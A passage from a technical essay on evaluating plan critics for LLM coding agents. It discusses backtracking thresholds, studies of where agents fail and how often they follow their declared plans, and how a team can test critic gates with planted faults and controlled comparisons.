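A small calculation shows why two failures might be a reasonable threshold. Suppose that 20% of the plans that pass the critic are flawed. A phase of a flawed plan always fails, and a phase of a sound plan fails 30% of the time, independently at each attempt. After one failure, the chance that the plan is flawed is:

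```
0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%
```

In an example with invented rates, the probability that the plan is flawed is 74% after two failures and 90% after three. Replacing the plan after one failure would discard a sound plan more often than a flawed one, while waiting for a third failure would usually waste an attempt.

Real failures are not independent. A difficult phase can fail repeatedly under a sound plan, so two failures are weaker evidence of a flawed plan than the calculation suggests. Khurana lists the fixed thresholds as a limitation and proposes using past repairs to learn when to backtrack.

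#### Faults that backtracking misses

ADP-MA has no rule for returning directly to an earlier phase. If the expansion critic misses the dropped status column in the revenue example, the second phase fails. Phase-level backtracking then restores the first phase's output, which still lacks the column, so the new expansion will probably fail too unless it rereads the original file. After the second failure, the system discards a correct plan. It would be better to use the schema contracts to find the step that dropped the column, then expand that step's phase again.

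Backtracking also depends on a visible failure. A revenue plan that counts refunded orders runs without error, so it doesn't trigger backtracking. For such cases, ADP-MA separately has a model judge whether the finished output is plausible and request a new plan if needed. On eight selected hard tasks, this check corrected three of the five wrong answers and left the three correct ones unchanged. That is promising, but eight tasks are very few, and revenue of 230 instead of 180 would probably look plausible.

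### Failures that no plan review can prevent

Many coding failures start after planning. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 proposals for substantial changes to large programs such as CPython and Kubernetes. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the original developers changed an average of about 5,500 lines of code to implement each one. The study tested 28 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and the best resolved 14% of the tasks.

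They then traced each failure to the stage where it arose. Fixed rules detected most kinds of failure, and a language model judged whether the agent had misunderstood the request or planned badly. Each failed solution counts as one unit, divided between stages if several things went wrong. These are the averages for the 28 agents:

| Stage | Units per agent | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 5.6 | 6% |
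| Planning | 5.2 | 6% |
| Finding the relevant code | 30.9 | 33% |
| Editing the code | 25.3 | 27% |
| Verifying the result | 14.0 | 15% |
| Repairing after a failure | 11.4 | 12% |
| Using tools | 0.4 | under 1% |

Planning accounts for between 0.6 and 10.5 units, depending on the agent. Nearly all of this comes from flawed plans, meaning plans that can't fully satisfy the requirement. Abandoned plans, which the agent stops following before the end, account for at most 0.8 units.

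These figures probably understate what a plan critic could prevent. The rules for finding and editing code compare the agent's changes with the developers' solution, which can turn up a fault in almost any failed attempt. A flawed plan then gets only part of the blame for that failure. The model that judged the plans did not see the developers' solution and was told to be conservative. Peng and colleagues describe the figures as diagnostic estimates.

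Some of the failures in finding code could also show up in a plan. In almost all of them, the agent reached some of the right files but missed others. If a plan lists the files to change, a critic that can search the code may notice that one is missing. Rubber Duck similarly found three files that still read an outdated value.

But even very good guidance leaves most of these tasks unsolved. Peng and colleagues gave three agents the file tree and interface descriptions from the developers' solution, which is more than any critic could normally supply. The share of tasks solved rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode. The agents knew where the changes belonged, but a plan review can't prevent an incorrect edit to the right file, or a final edit that the agent never tests.

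#### Agents that don't follow the plan

A critic's approval of a plan is of little use if the agent then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and gave each plan to an ordinary agent loop. The agent could see the plan but didn't have to follow it. They counted a plan as followed if a program could match every step to the agent's actions in the right order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

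On a benchmark of real software issues, agents followed about 12% to 25% of the plans, depending on the model. The range was about 13% to 26% for plans with four or five steps and about 4% to 16% for plans with six or seven. On a sample of household tasks, the matching program agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other only slightly more.

It can be sensible for the agent to leave the plan when it learns something the planner couldn't have known. But a plan may do little good if the agent is free to ignore it. With DeepSeek-V4, the agent resolved 38% of the software issues without a plan and 36% with an optional one. It resolved 44% under the best of four enforced planning methods, in which the system broke the task into subgoals and handed them to separate workers.

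A simpler remedy is to repeat the plan while the agent works. Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan into the conversation every five steps, and success rates improved for the models they tested.

Oota and colleagues also had a model grade plans for household tasks from 0 to 3 before execution, using only the goal, the available tools and the plan. This is close to a plan critic's job, but the grades barely predicted success. The correlation was never stronger than 0.181, so grades accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in results. Most groups of plans averaged above 2.4, which left little room to separate good plans from bad ones. A critic might still recognize a hopeless plan, but plans that look better after critique don't show that the gate works.

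### How to test a gate

The most important measure is how many finished jobs are correct, but that number alone doesn't show whether to change the critic, the planner or the threshold. A team can find that out by testing the critics on prepared plans before testing the complete system.

#### Plans with known faults

The team should start the test set with plans that have led to correct results, preferably in several runs, and use them to measure false alarms. It then copies each plan and plants one fault in the copy to measure false acceptances.

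Peng and colleagues made incorrect versions of working software in three ways to check that their tests were strict enough. The same changes can be made to plans:

| Change | Example in the revenue plan |
|---|---|
| Remove something the task requires | Delete the phase that removes refunds |
| Alter a value, condition or boundary | Group revenue by quarter instead of month |
| Change the structure or order | Remove refunds after adding up the revenue |

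The set of faults for the expansion critic should include dropped columns, missing tests and parallel steps that edit the same file. The team should also carry out each altered plan to confirm that the fault causes the expected harm.

Planted faults may be easier to spot than the planner's own, as they were for GPT-4 in Blocksworld, so the test set also needs failed plans that the planner wrote. A set of 100 flawed plans is too small to tell two similar critics apart, because if a critic passes 20 of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

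#### Plans before and after revision

Next, the planner revises the plans that the critic rejected, and the team carries out both the original and revised versions. If the original works and the revision fails, the planner has over-corrected. The damage rate in the one-round formula is the share of falsely flagged plans that the planner over-corrects.

*CyberCorrect* (2026) calls this kind of damage "overshoot", a term from control theory, and proposes measuring its rate separately from final accuracy. Repairs also need their own count, because ADP-MA's net loss of seven queries could mean seven damaged and none repaired, or 17 damaged and ten repaired. In the second case, it might be worth keeping the critic and restricting what the planner may change.

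Counting repairs also helps show whether the critic or the reviser is at fault. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, a checking program gives models detailed feedback when they break a rule. Even so, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected only 65% of its errors, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. A team with results like these would gain little from a critic that finds more faults.

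#### The complete system

The last test runs five versions of the system on the same tasks:

| Version | Plan critic | Expansion critic | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | whatever it needs |
| B | on | off | whatever it needs |
| C | off | on | whatever it needs |
| D | on | on | whatever it needs |
| E | off | off | as much as D |

Comparing B and C with A shows what each critic contributes alone, and D shows whether the second critic still helps when the first is present. All five versions should start from the same saved first draft of each plan, so that a lucky draft doesn't favour one version. To test Khurana's claim that critique is worth having on complex tasks, the team should divide the tasks into simple and complex before seeing any results.

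The log should record each critique, each revision and any backtracking. If a critic led to changes in only five of 100 plans, it can't have caused a difference of seven correct answers.

Repeated runs are essential. Liu and colleagues found 96 cases in which a model solved an issue without a plan after failing with the standard plan, but when they repeated the experiments, the result was consistent in only 31 of them. A team also needs enough tasks. If two versions get different results on 20% of tasks, it takes a little over 300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven percentage points.

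Version E is included because critique also gives the system extra attempts. Without critics, the system could use the same budget to retry the code more times, or to generate several complete solutions and have a model pick one without knowing the right answer.

Oota and colleagues show how much this control can matter. On household tasks, picking the best of four planning methods for each task with hindsight beat the best single method by 4 to 24 points, depending on the model. Most of this apparent advantage came from the extra attempts rather than from matching the method to the task. When the researchers gave the best single method three tries at each task, the remaining difference was between −2.5 and +2.7 points across three benchmarks. If version D beats A but only matches E, the team could get the same benefit by dropping the critics and running more attempts.
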